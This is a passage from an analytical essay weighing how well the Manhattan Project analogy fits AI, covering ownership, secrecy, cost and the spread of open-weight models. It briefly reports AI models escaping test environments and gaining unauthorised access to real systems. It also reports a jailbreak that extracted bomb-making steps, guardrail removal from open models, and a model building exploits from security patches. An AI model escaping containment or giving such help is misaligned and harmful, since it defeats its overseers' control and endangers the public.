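Szilard tried a petition next. In a letter to colleagues, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he pointed out that people condemned ordinary Germans for keeping silent about Nazi crimes, and that scientists who failed to speak out would have much less excuse. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the Trinity test, and has 70 signatures. The signers included senior physicists, a technician and a woman whose job title was "Computer", then the term for a person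 who did calculations.

The petition was milder than Szilard had first wanted. It asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Truman never saw it. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, held it until August, and an assistant to Stimson filed it as secret. Few of the signatories kept working in the weapons industry, some because they couldn't get clearance and others because they no longer wanted to.

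The Manhattan Project scientists had far more influence before the government had a bomb than afterwards. Szilard helped persuade Roosevelt to start the project, but couldn't get a petition about the bomb's use to Truman. The December 2026 Common Dreams essay's view that the project shows how much influence scientists have is therefore only half true of these scientists. Their loss of influence is a good argument for AI researchers to raise objections early.

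Cooper offers some present-day counterparts. Ed Newton-Rex resigned from Stability AI, and Suchir Balaji from OpenAI, over the use of copyrighted work to train models. Meredith Whittaker spoke up for Google workers who objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to use AI in drone surveillance and targeting. The comparison with Rotblat is generous, because a dispute over payment to musicians is far less grave than Hiroshima. The Google protest is more revealing because Karp also cites it. He sees engineers failing their country, while Cooper sees an echo of Meitner, so knowing the history doesn't settle what scientists' responsibilities are.

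### Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were racing towards AI that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives". *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Fortune, reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) put the count on the first post at 169 million by the following week.

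Coxon also wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". Taken literally, that puts AI above nuclear weapons without mentioning them.

Colleagues supported Coxon in public. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI in line with human intentions, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. TIME put the industry's alarm on its cover with *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026).

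Others asked how much Coxon could know. Fortune's headline referred to what he had seen in three years "at the lab", but the article explained that the three years covered both companies. The political analyst Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon had reached such a firm conclusion after "six weeks on the job". Galloway (2026), in *Oppenheimer, Inc*, wrote that Coxon had spent four months at Anthropic. His short time there is a fair reason to doubt that he knew Anthropic well, but a weaker reason to dismiss a warning about both companies, especially after Hubinger had endorsed it.

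Galloway, a business commentator, made the Oppenheimer comparison in this coverage. He asked whether, in 1946, Americans would have let Oppenheimer raise money from the investment firm Sequoia Capital and sell nuclear weapons to the United Arab Emirates and Procter & Gamble. He complained that a few people collect the profits from AI while the public bears the risks, and he called it "obnoxious and unhelpful" for founders to discover the danger after becoming billionaires.

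Torenberg had also turned Oppenheimer into a businessman six months earlier. His Oppenheimer has too many scruples to sell the government a bomb it can use freely, while Galloway's has none and will sell to a soap company.

### Is it a story about one man?

Oppenheimer was one of a huge number of people on the Manhattan Project, none of whom ordered the attack on Hiroshima. In real life, as in the film, he told Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands. Truman later called him a crybaby in a letter, apparently believing that the president was responsible. Applied to AI, the story of one tormented genius leaves out investors, boards, customers and officials. Galloway's joke works because it includes some of them.

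Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, asks why a whole group of physicists kept building something they knew could wipe out humanity. This avoids the problem by directing attention to the pressures on everyone involved instead of one man's character. He searched Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for answers and found some that sound "eerily similar" to what AI developers say today. He concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, people are extremely likely to build it, which is a lot to infer from a single wartime project.

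Assigning responsibility to an entire system risks letting each person in it use Hinton's old excuse, much as Nolan complained that companies use the word "algorithm" to avoid responsibility. Szilard's petition suggests a way around this, since 70 people acted together and each signed their name.

### AI staff can leave

People who build AI can resign and speak much more freely than the physicists could, so by the logic of Szilard's letter they have less excuse for keeping quiet. Oppenheimer worked for a government at war, at a fenced site where security officers opened his mail. Rotblat couldn't explain his departure even to friends, while Coxon explained his to a huge audience. The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

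Those who agree with Coxon but stay in their jobs face a harder choice. Fortune reported that two people still working at Anthropic had replied to his post in agreement.

These employees are more like Franck's committee than like Oppenheimer. They can learn about a system before the public sees it, but someone else, usually a chief executive, decides whether to release it. If they left, they could speak more freely but would lose access to the evidence that makes them worth listening to.

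### Does the warning sell the product?

Anyone who compares their own work with the atomic bomb is also telling customers and investors that it is extremely powerful. Sceptics made this charge as soon as Coxon posted his warning. He denied that it was a "marketing stunt", but both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argued that the choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich.

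Ball made a subtler version of the argument in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in the British magazine Prospect in October 2026. He argues, without accusing AI researchers of lying, that the industry cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and now seems to believe it. According to the myth, AI is dangerous precisely because such geniuses made it.

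Ball is dismayed that journalists hardly asked where the claims came from and assumed that the people making the technology must know best. When Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." It would have been better to ask how anyone arrives at such a number. Knowing how to build a system doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on the world, as Oppenheimer's panel admitted about atomic power.

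Experts have also profited from issuing warnings before. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, discusses Benjamin Wilson's history of American experts during the Cold War. In Wilson's account, they gained money and power by campaigning publicly for arms control, advising the government and working privately for weapons makers.

But a warning can benefit the person who gives it and still be true. Szilard's 1939 letter asked the government to work closely with physicists like him, and he was right that a bomb was possible. A speaker's interests are a reason to look for other evidence, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements in summer 2026 that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These incidents don't show that AI will kill everyone, but people can find them worrying without trusting Coxon's judgment.

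The charge of self-promotion also fits some speakers better than others. It fits Karp, who was recommending the kind of product his company sells, and executives who are about to sell shares. It fits Hinton and Coxon less well, because both gave up jobs at the companies whose products they were supposedly promoting. Their departures are decent evidence that they were sincere, though they could still be wrong.

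Ball's own examples count against his claim that the AI industry imposed the story of extinction. He notes that such warnings are years old and mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who wants AI companies to stop. His title makes the stronger claim that AI won't kill his readers, but an account of who spread a fear, and why, can't establish that.

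## Where does it mislead about how AI is developed?

Critics of the nuclear comparison have concentrated on how AI is built, which readers can check more easily than whether it is as dangerous as a nuclear bomb. Most of the critics' facts are right, but a few are out of date. Defenders of the comparison sometimes reply that the difference in how the two technologies are developed is exactly what worries them.

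### One weapon, thousands of products

Nuclear weapons are good for destroying things or threatening to. Kaushik and Korda, in *Panic about overhyped AI risk* (Vox, 2023), mention one exception, some "ill-fated and short-lived" Cold War attempts to use nuclear explosions for construction. They add that only states can use such weapons. AI, by contrast, ranges from social media algorithms to medical diagnosis, and private citizens can use it fairly easily.

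Kaushik and Korda partly blamed the news for the confusion. They complained that scientists they admired kept turning up in push alerts for vaguely likening AI to nuclear weapons. They also cited a recent viral story about an Air Force simulation in which a drone tried to kill its operator. The simulation never happened, and the official who described it later called it a "thought exercise".

But one of the two had also tricked ChatGPT into explaining how to make a bomb from fertiliser and diesel fuel, and how to add radioactive material to it. So a product with thousands of harmless uses can also help with a very harmful one, which is roughly how AI companies defend the comparison. In *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) put the problem to Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, who said AI is "like a factory that produces cars, micro scooters, animals, and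 nuclear weapons" all at once. Clark said the company's job is to work out which products society shouldn't have and help the government keep them off the market. Anthropic had spent years working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, to test its models' knowledge of nuclear technology.

The factory comparison is a fair reply to Kaushik and Korda, since something can be dangerous without being only a weapon. But a real factory would make warheads and scooters on separate production lines, and someone could close the warhead line. Klyman and Piliero doubt that AI can be separated this way, because the same capabilities that make it useful to a chemist also make it useful to a poisoner.

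The comparison works better with nuclear technology as a whole, because headlines that liken AI to the bomb leave out the benefits. Mallory Stewart, who oversaw arms control at the State Department under Biden, told Angry Planet that the nuclear age had brought new medicines as well as weapons.

### Who owns it?

Thompson had also asked Clark why private companies should be allowed to build AI for profit if it is like a nuclear weapon. American law doesn't let them build nuclear weapons. Thompson noted that people use the comparison to argue for export controls, government attention and international cooperation, but seem to drop it when discussing ownership. In January 2026, for example, Dario Amodei had said that allowing exports of advanced Nvidia chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Clark answered by again distinguishing between the factory's products.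 His answer may explain how a company should handle AI, but it doesn't address Thompson's question about why a company should have it.

The economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) sees ownership as the main difference between AI and the Manhattan Project in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new 'Manhattan Project'"), the Arabic version of a Financial Times column. The wartime project was a model of state-run industrial policy, and it began an era of government-funded research at big universities. AI grew out of the private sector, from the same technical and commercial thinking as search engines and advertising algorithms. Technology companies first paid for it with their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as the race became more expensive. Tooze thinks the dangers of the technology are now linked to risky bonds and fragile financial engineering.

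Tooze also sees a change in the main characters, from scientists, soldiers and officials to business executives with huge conflicts of interest. People suspect these executives of warning about catastrophe to protect their market, and nobody in 1945 had reason to suspect Oppenheimer of that. Tooze suggests that a film about AI would have to combine *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's comedy in which a rogue general starts a nuclear war, with *Wall Street*.

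The newsletter essay *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) argues that historical comparisons like this one are comforting, whereas most critics complain that the nuclear comparison frightens people. Readers find it comforting because they already know that governments managed the nuclear arms race and that the West won the Cold War. This is a sharp criticism of officials who promise a second Manhattan Project, because people remember that the first succeeded. It is less fair to the people who signed the extinction statement, few of whom are likely to have found the comparison comforting.

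The line between state and business was also less clear in the 1940s than the contrast suggests. DuPont built and ran the reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, that made plutonium for the bomb. Tooze cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to private contractors, who tried to keep the government alarmed. But DuPont took a profit of one dollar for its wartime work and never owned a bomb, whereas an AI company owns its models and decides who can buy access to them.

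### A much bigger bill

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, a 2019 essay by Martin and Halina, argues that the wartime concentration of talent was unusual. Many of central Europe's leading physicists and mathematicians had moved to the United States in the 1930s, and the war let the government put them to work on a single goal under strict secrecy. Martin and Halina suspect that many people who want a Manhattan Project for AI would be appalled if the government took researchers from their jobs and shut them away in a remote laboratory.

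In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that there are hundreds of thousands of AI specialists, working for companies rather than government laboratories, and that nobody can keep secrets on that scale. But a large workforce doesn't by itself make secrecy impossible. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak, and most of them didn't know what they were making. That kept the secret from the American public, but not from Soviet spies.

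Martin and Halina underestimated how fast AI investment would grow. They thought only a rich state, probably at war, would spend as much on one technical project as the United States spent on the bomb, and they expected worldwide AI investment to reach that scale only over several decades. Tooze (2026), in *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*, cites an estimate by the economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh that investment in data centres and related AI infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or about $1.3 trillion a year. That is 3.6 per cent of American GDP. Even if the Manhattan Project would cost $40 billion today, the AI industry would be spending the equivalent of about thirty Manhattan Projects a year.

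| | Manhattan Project | AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2 billion, or about $30 billion in 2019 dollars, according to Martin and Halina | A projected $10.3 trillion on infrastructure from 2025 to 2032, in the estimate Tooze reports |
| People | Nearly 130,000 at the peak in 1944 | Hundreds of thousands of specialists, according to AI Snake Oil |
| Years | 1942 to 1946 | No agreed start or end |
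| Customers | The US government | The public; ChatGPT alone gained 100 million users within months, according to Klyman and Piliero |
| Secrecy | The army controlled sites, staff and information | Each company decides what to publish, sell or hold back |

AI development has more money behind it than the Manhattan Project did, but nobody is in charge of that money, which makes the two less alike. Klyman and Piliero report that companies around the world built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two. A reader who pictures a second Manhattan Project will probably imagine something much smaller and better organised than the AI industry.

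Some people think it is a scandal that private companies are developing AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that letting a San Francisco start-up develop superintelligence was an "insane proposition", and told readers to imagine "if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes this in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, an essay about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Patel agrees that it is crazy to entrust such a technology to private companies, but sees no reason to think the Pentagon or the White House would do better. Aschenbrenner's joke is a legitimate use of the comparison because it draws attention to who owns AI, whereas calling the industry a Manhattan Project obscures this.

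### How would anyone know it was finished?

Herbert Lin, a Stanford specialist in nuclear weapons and cybersecurity, told Wired that he knew when the Manhattan Project was done because it had exploded a bomb, but that he didn't know what a Manhattan Project for AI would mean (Gault, 2025, *Nuclear Experts Say Mixing AI and Nuclear Weapons Is Inevitable*).

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that building the bomb made sense as a goal because nobody could doubt an explosion and its effects were immediate. In their account, the bomb helped end the war quickly and then changed relations between states. They argue that reaching AGI, which many AI companies treat as their end goal, would be neither unmistakable nor immediate in its effects.

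They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a problem with each:

- Some depend on AI's effects on the world. In 2018 OpenAI defined AGI as systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", but nobody can test that in a laboratory, because it depends partly on which jobs people let AI do.
- Some depend on what happens inside the system, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect. That is very hard to observe.
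- Most depend on test scores, which a developer can raise without making the system much more useful.

When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, but others saw only a marginal improvement. Models have become far more capable since then, without any event that everyone recognised as AI's Trinity test. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right about this half of their argument. Because no clear event marks the arrival of AGI, a company can announce it whenever it needs investors or staff, and they point out that AI companies have enormous incentives to do so.

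The other half of the argument, that AI's economic effects will take decades as electricity's did, looks weaker. The reasoning was that businesses would first have to develop products, train workers and reorganise. According to Derek Thompson, Anthropic's annualised revenue more than doubled between December 2025 and March 2026, from $9 billion to over $20 billion. Sales don't measure productivity, but they do show that customers are already buying AI on a large scale.

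*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, proposes a different threshold. It predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of improving itself and become so capable that their views about what it can't do will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong about this, and they want early-warning systems for it. Such a loop would be far more important than a company announcing AGI. But it could begin gradually, with people arguing for months about whether it had started, whereas it was immediately clear that the Trinity test had worked.

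The bomb's development had a less clear endpoint than it seems to in retrospect. Tooze points out that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation, and that nuclear weapons became a threat to humanity only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. The first full-scale hydrogen bomb, tested in 1952, was roughly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Stewart told Angry Planet that the nuclear danger is easier to grasp than AI because "it's not an evolving risk". That is true of a finished warhead, but the danger did evolve over the first ten years. Writers who want to compare AI with a threat to the whole species should use the 1952 test rather than the first atomic bombs.

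### What the makers know beforehand

Martin and Halina call it a myth that the Manhattan Project was a triumph of nuclear physics. Physicists had done most of the hard science before it began. The project's problems were largely in engineering, such as separating the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs from the common one, and making plutonium detonate properly. AI researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence to work from, so they train a model and then test it to find out what it can do. In its work with the nuclear agency, for example, Anthropic had to question its own model to find out what information about bombs it could provide.

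Bomb designers were less certain than this contrast implies. Before Trinity, the physicists at Los Alamos held a betting pool on the size of the explosion. Edward Teller guessed the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT and Oppenheimer guessed 300. The actual yield was about 20,000. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected because they had overlooked a reaction in the fuel. Its fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

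In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) notes that scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the amount of data and computing power used to train it, still predict performance with reasonable accuracy. But Makrehchi also records that large models have surprised people with new ways of using tools and with how well they handle unfamiliar tasks. An AI company can therefore have a good idea of how much better its next model will be overall without knowing which new things it will be able to do.

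AI developers have to decide whether to use what they have made while they are still finding out what it can do. The story of Oppenheimer encourages readers to assume that the people in charge already understand what they have made and are wrestling with whether to use it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test badly misjudged the size of the explosion, but they knew it would be an explosion, whereas an AI company can be wrong about what kind of thing its product will do.

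Narayanan and Kapoor think this ignorance is less alarming than it sounds, because a system's abilities are different from its power. People decide whether it can spend money, run experiments or act without supervision. This argument became less reassuring after the breakouts of summer 2026, when models used power that nobody had decided to give them.

### Blast or winter

In the CISAC essay published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack raise another objection, about how AI does harm. They think people who compare AI with the bomb have the wrong part of a nuclear war in mind. They propose nuclear winter instead, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, harvests fail and people starve in countries that no missile hit. Nobody can say exactly how such a disaster would spread. They see AI the same way, as a disruption that passes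 from one system to another, and give the examples of disinformation, political polarisation and fake media that weaken people's sense of what is real.

They also object to the image of a blast because, they argue, treating nuclear war as all or nothing drove some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race. A reader who expects AI to end the world suddenly may likewise ignore smaller harms, or conclude that AI must be safe because no such catastrophe has happened.

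Nuclear winter is an odd choice for making the comparison more accurate, though. It could kill far more people than the explosions by causing a global famine, and none of the present harms they list is close to that scale. It also begins with a sudden event, a nuclear war, whereas distrust and polarisation build up without one. Their examples show that some of AI's harms are slow, but others could be sudden, such as an attack using AI that shut down a country's hospitals.

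Klyman and Piliero write that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, "has not yet caused mass deaths". People who want rules for AI are therefore asking governments to act on a forecast, and a picture of a mushroom cloud can make the predicted harm look as if it has already happened.

### The Industrial Revolution instead?

Patel prefers to compare AI with industrialisation. He argues that AI, unlike a single-purpose bomb, has thousands of uses in every part of the economy. If governments had applied Ben Thompson's reasoning about Anthropic to the Industrial Revolution, they could have requisitioned any factory and destroyed any manufacturer that refused to cooperate. Free societies instead restricted particular dangerous products and uses. Patel wants the same for AI, with bans on destructive uses such as cyberattacks and laws against governments using AI for surveillance.

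Patel is suspicious of broader regulation because a government could stretch terms like "catastrophic risk" to cover whatever it disliked. It might call a model manipulative for telling users that the president's tariffs were a mistake. He contrasts this with Anthropic's safety roadmap, which suggests that rules for the most advanced AI may need to be closer to those for nuclear energy or finance than to today's approach to software.

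Patel counts nuclear weapons among the dangerous products of industrialisation, but his history doesn't account for governments doing much more than banning harmful uses of them. They took control of the material, the factories and the finished weapons. His comparison with industrialisation therefore fits most of what AI does but is a poor guide to its most dangerous abilities, which are usually what people who mention the bomb are talking about. Patel also finds nuclear history useful himself, since he admires the norm against using nuclear weapons in war and wants a similar one against mass surveillance with AI.

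Writing in Foreign Policy, Chakravorti (2026) argues against reflexively comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution and electrification. He prefers the comparison with nuclear weapons because both technologies carry systemic risks, meaning failures that spread well beyond where they start, and both need coordination. He also sees brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions in the early years of both. In the 1950s, for example, people in Salt Lake City traded penny shares in uranium companies.

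Chakravorti's parallels are mostly about the world around the two technologies, so he could accept almost every difference in how people developed them. But some of his points fit the Industrial Revolution equally well. Victorian investors lost fortunes on railway shares, and factories ran for decades without proper safety laws. Brinkmanship between states and the possibility of a global disaster are better reasons to prefer the nuclear comparison. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) is doubtful about the brinkmanship. She expects AGI to enter international politics the way earlier "non-kinetic" innovations (those that don't work by physical force) did.

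Makrehchi uses the nuclear comparison for rare disasters and an industrial one for work and the economy, but they lead to conflicting advice. He recommends export controls and tracking of computing power on the basis of the first, and open standards and computing power as public infrastructure on the basis of the second. He suggests ordinary rules for most uses of AI and special precautions for extreme ones, but the same model can be used for both.

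Martin and Halina compare AI to the electrical grid instead. The grid started in the private sector, grew piecemeal and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. This describes how companies have developed AI much better than the Manhattan Project does, although the grid has no parallel to the worry that AI could start improving itself. Martin and Halina write that the comparison hasn't caught on because nuclear weapons attract attention, while the grid is "pedestrian and mundane".

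### Holding back the strongest models

One of these differences, secrecy, has narrowed considerably. In 2023, companies released new AI models that anyone with an internet connection could try. By late 2026, the leading companies were holding back their strongest models and briefing governments on dangerous abilities before telling the public. Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right that nobody can keep the general knowledge of how to build AI secret. But a company can keep a particular model to itself for months. During that time, as at Los Alamos, a small group knows about abilities that everyone else can only guess at.

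Los Alamos belonged to the government, so it had no need to brief the government on its discoveries as an outside body, as AI companies do. An AI company that holds back a model still owns it, can use it for its own research and can sell a weaker version in the meantime. In March 2026 Torenberg asked whether Americans should accept a world in which Oppenheimer and his friends had better access to the bomb than their government did. At the time, the Pentagon could buy much the same models as anyone else, but the question is more pressing when the best models are not for sale.

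Reporters could try ChatGPT themselves, but when nobody outside a company can use its model, they depend heavily on what the company chooses to tell them. The Manhattan Project had similar control over what reporters could learn. In 1945 it recruited William Laurence, a science reporter at the New York Times, who helped write the government's announcements about the bomb.

Secrecy also makes Patel's position harder to apply. He concedes that if only one organisation could build overwhelmingly powerful AI, and might use it to take over the world, that organisation should not be a private company. He doesn't expect this to happen, because several leading companies are close together. Outsiders used to be able to check that by comparing the models on sale, but they can't compare models that the companies keep to themselves.

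## Where does it mislead about how AI spreads?

A company that keeps its best model on its own servers can decide who uses it, much as a government controls who gets near its warheads. The company loses that control once outsiders have the model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without permission. No government has ever offered nuclear bombs to the public, but in November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a leading model, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, as an open-weight model by putting its weights on a public website for anyone to download.

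### What has to travel

A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the kind a bomb can use. The rest is chemically identical, so a plant has to separate the two repeatedly by a tiny difference in weight. At Oak Ridge, the Manhattan Project did part of this work in a building about half a mile long. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a country has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from dangerously radioactive fuel. Both routes usually take years, and the plants are hard to hide from satellites and spies.

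The Soviet Union's first bomb shows how much the material matters. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the device the Soviets tested in 1949 was nearly a copy. The design saved them time, but they still had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract the plutonium, which took most of the four years.

Someone who stole an AI model could skip all of this. Training a leading model costs a great deal, but the result is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and copying it leaves the original with its owner. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive and take about three hours to download over a one-gigabit connection.

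Makrehchi finds the nuclear comparison useful for thinking about rare disasters, but he calls the speed at which AI spreads the key difference between the two technologies. He worries that treaties may be too slow to keep up.

### Published on purpose

AI developers often give their models away, but people who think of AI as a bomb will probably imagine it spreading through theft or smuggling. Experts whom Gibbons quotes pointed out in Foreign Affairs that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to these giveaways. They called the capability that AI companies release "improvable", which matters because people who download a model can train it further for purposes its maker never considered.

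The closest nuclear precedent for releasing a model's weights is probably the Smyth Report, the US government's general account of how it had made the bomb, published days after the attack on Nagasaki. Soviet scientists read it in translation, but they still needed uranium to build a bomb, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights has the product itself.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn point out in AI Frontiers that companies have a commercial reason to make their AI models widely available. Governments with nuclear weapons have no such reason to hand them out, although some have helped allies build their own.

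Developers can't enforce any rules about how a model's weights are used once they have released them. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) warned that people can remove the guardrails from open-weight models. Some models have few guardrails to begin with. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that testers gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

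A developer can still weaken a model before releasing it. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) describes how Moonshot measured its model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, and deliberately reduced it. This is harder to get around than training a model to refuse, because a user can't unlock a skill the model doesn't have. But a determined user might be able to train some of that skill back in, and Moonshot can't recall the copies it has released.

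Governments have more influence over models that stay on a company's servers than over models people can download. In June 2026 foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, responded that export controls on software and data have been far less effective than controls on physical goods. Anthropic could switch off access to its own computers, but a similar restriction would not have worked on a model that people had already downloaded.

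### "You either have them or you don't"

Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear control system as an "export cartel". Its members supply nuclear material for power stations and withhold it from countries that want weapons. The cartel works only if nobody can get the material elsewhere. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no ingredient as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium.

They also argue that a country crosses a threshold when it gets its first bomb, whereas AI becomes more valuable by degrees. Even one crude bomb changes how every other government treats its owner. Their example is Iran, whose enrichment plants Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025 out of fear of a first weapon. A first AI model has no such effect. Its importance depends on how good it is, as with aircraft carriers or machine guns.

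If Horowitz and Kahn are right, a government that wants to stop AI from spreading has no clear point at which it has succeeded or failed. Stopping a country from getting its first bomb is a definite success, but keeping a rival's models six months behind is only a temporary advantage. They say that export controls gain time, and that the main question is what to do with it. They add that slightly older open models may be good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, in which case controlling the newest models would not affect most uses.

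An experiment by the research group Epoch AI, described in its *Open-weight models*, supports this last point. When the developers of the web browser Firefox fix a security flaw, the fix can become public before the update reaches users. Epoch AI gave such fixes to the open-weight model GLM 5.3, which identified the flaws from them and built working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. GLM 5.3 did this despite being months behind the best private models at hacking.

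The experiment also complicates the claim that AI's value grows only by degrees. A model that can turn a fix into an attack is much more useful to a criminal than one that nearly can. AI therefore has many thresholds, which models cross at different times for different tasks. It would be harder to base a treaty on these than on the single line between having the bomb and not having it.

Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, which would make AI much more like nuclear weapons, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. But people who want nuclear-style controls are often worried about this case, so an argument based on today's models is unlikely to persuade them.

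### Forty-nine months and three

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb about 49 months after the Trinity test. Even now, only nine states have nuclear weapons.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best model that a company sold to the public. He scored models on an index that combines many tests, then measured how much earlier a company's commercial model had first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

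Other measurements give longer gaps, especially for hacking. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Epoch AI put the hacking gap at six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

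| Who measured | What they measured | When | How far behind open-weight models were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General ability | December 2026 | 93 days |

The 49-month figure is based on a first nuclear test, and the three-month figure is a gap between test scores. Because these measure different things, it would be meaningless to divide one by the other and conclude that AI spreads sixteen times as fast as the bomb.

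The Soviet test gave the bomb to one more government, while Moonshot's release gave its model to everyone with a good internet connection. The headline would therefore understate how widely AI spreads. It would also exaggerate how closely Moonshot had caught up. American aircraft soon picked up fallout from the Soviet test, confirming that the bomb worked, but a model that matches another's average score may still be worse at the task that matters. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 sets of tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare their models for questions they have already seen.

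The starting date is also debatable. Raschka counts from the day a private model went on sale, but he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Historians date the American bomb from a secret test, so counting the same way for AI would make the gap longer than three months, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

The gap in days also grows when the model itself doesn't change. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. The Soviet bomb didn't get worse as the Americans improved theirs. The number of days also doesn't show how much less capable a model is. Epoch AI also expresses its four-month gap as eight points on its own index, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

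In all of these measurements, the gap was less than a year. Controlling the leading companies would therefore probably leave only months to prepare before a dangerous ability reached the public, unless the developers of open models stopped releasing their models.

### Could chips be the uranium?

Christopher Nolan doubted that nuclear-style control could work for something that doesn't need massive industrial processes. He was right about copying a model, but making the chips used to train a model is among the most demanding industrial processes.

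Horowitz and Kahn themselves call computing power the closest thing AI has to uranium. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The American company NVIDIA dominates chip design. This concentration should make chips easier to control than uranium, which is mined on several continents. Large data centres also need buildings, cooling equipment and power lines that satellites can photograph. This is why proposals for an AI version of the IAEA often have inspectors count chips.

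The chips are also concentrated in the United States. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone there and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. An American government would therefore be well placed to restrict who trains the largest models.

It might not keep that position. Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of NVIDIA chips into China, and they expect Chinese companies to learn to make comparable ones. The total supply is also growing fast. Bogaart and colleagues report that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months.

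Uranium enrichment became easier too. Gas centrifuges use a small fraction of the electricity that the huge wartime plants needed, and Iran installed some inside a mountain at Fordow. So non-proliferation has survived one big improvement in efficiency, but that improvement made it harder and took decades to spread.

### Ten to the power of 26

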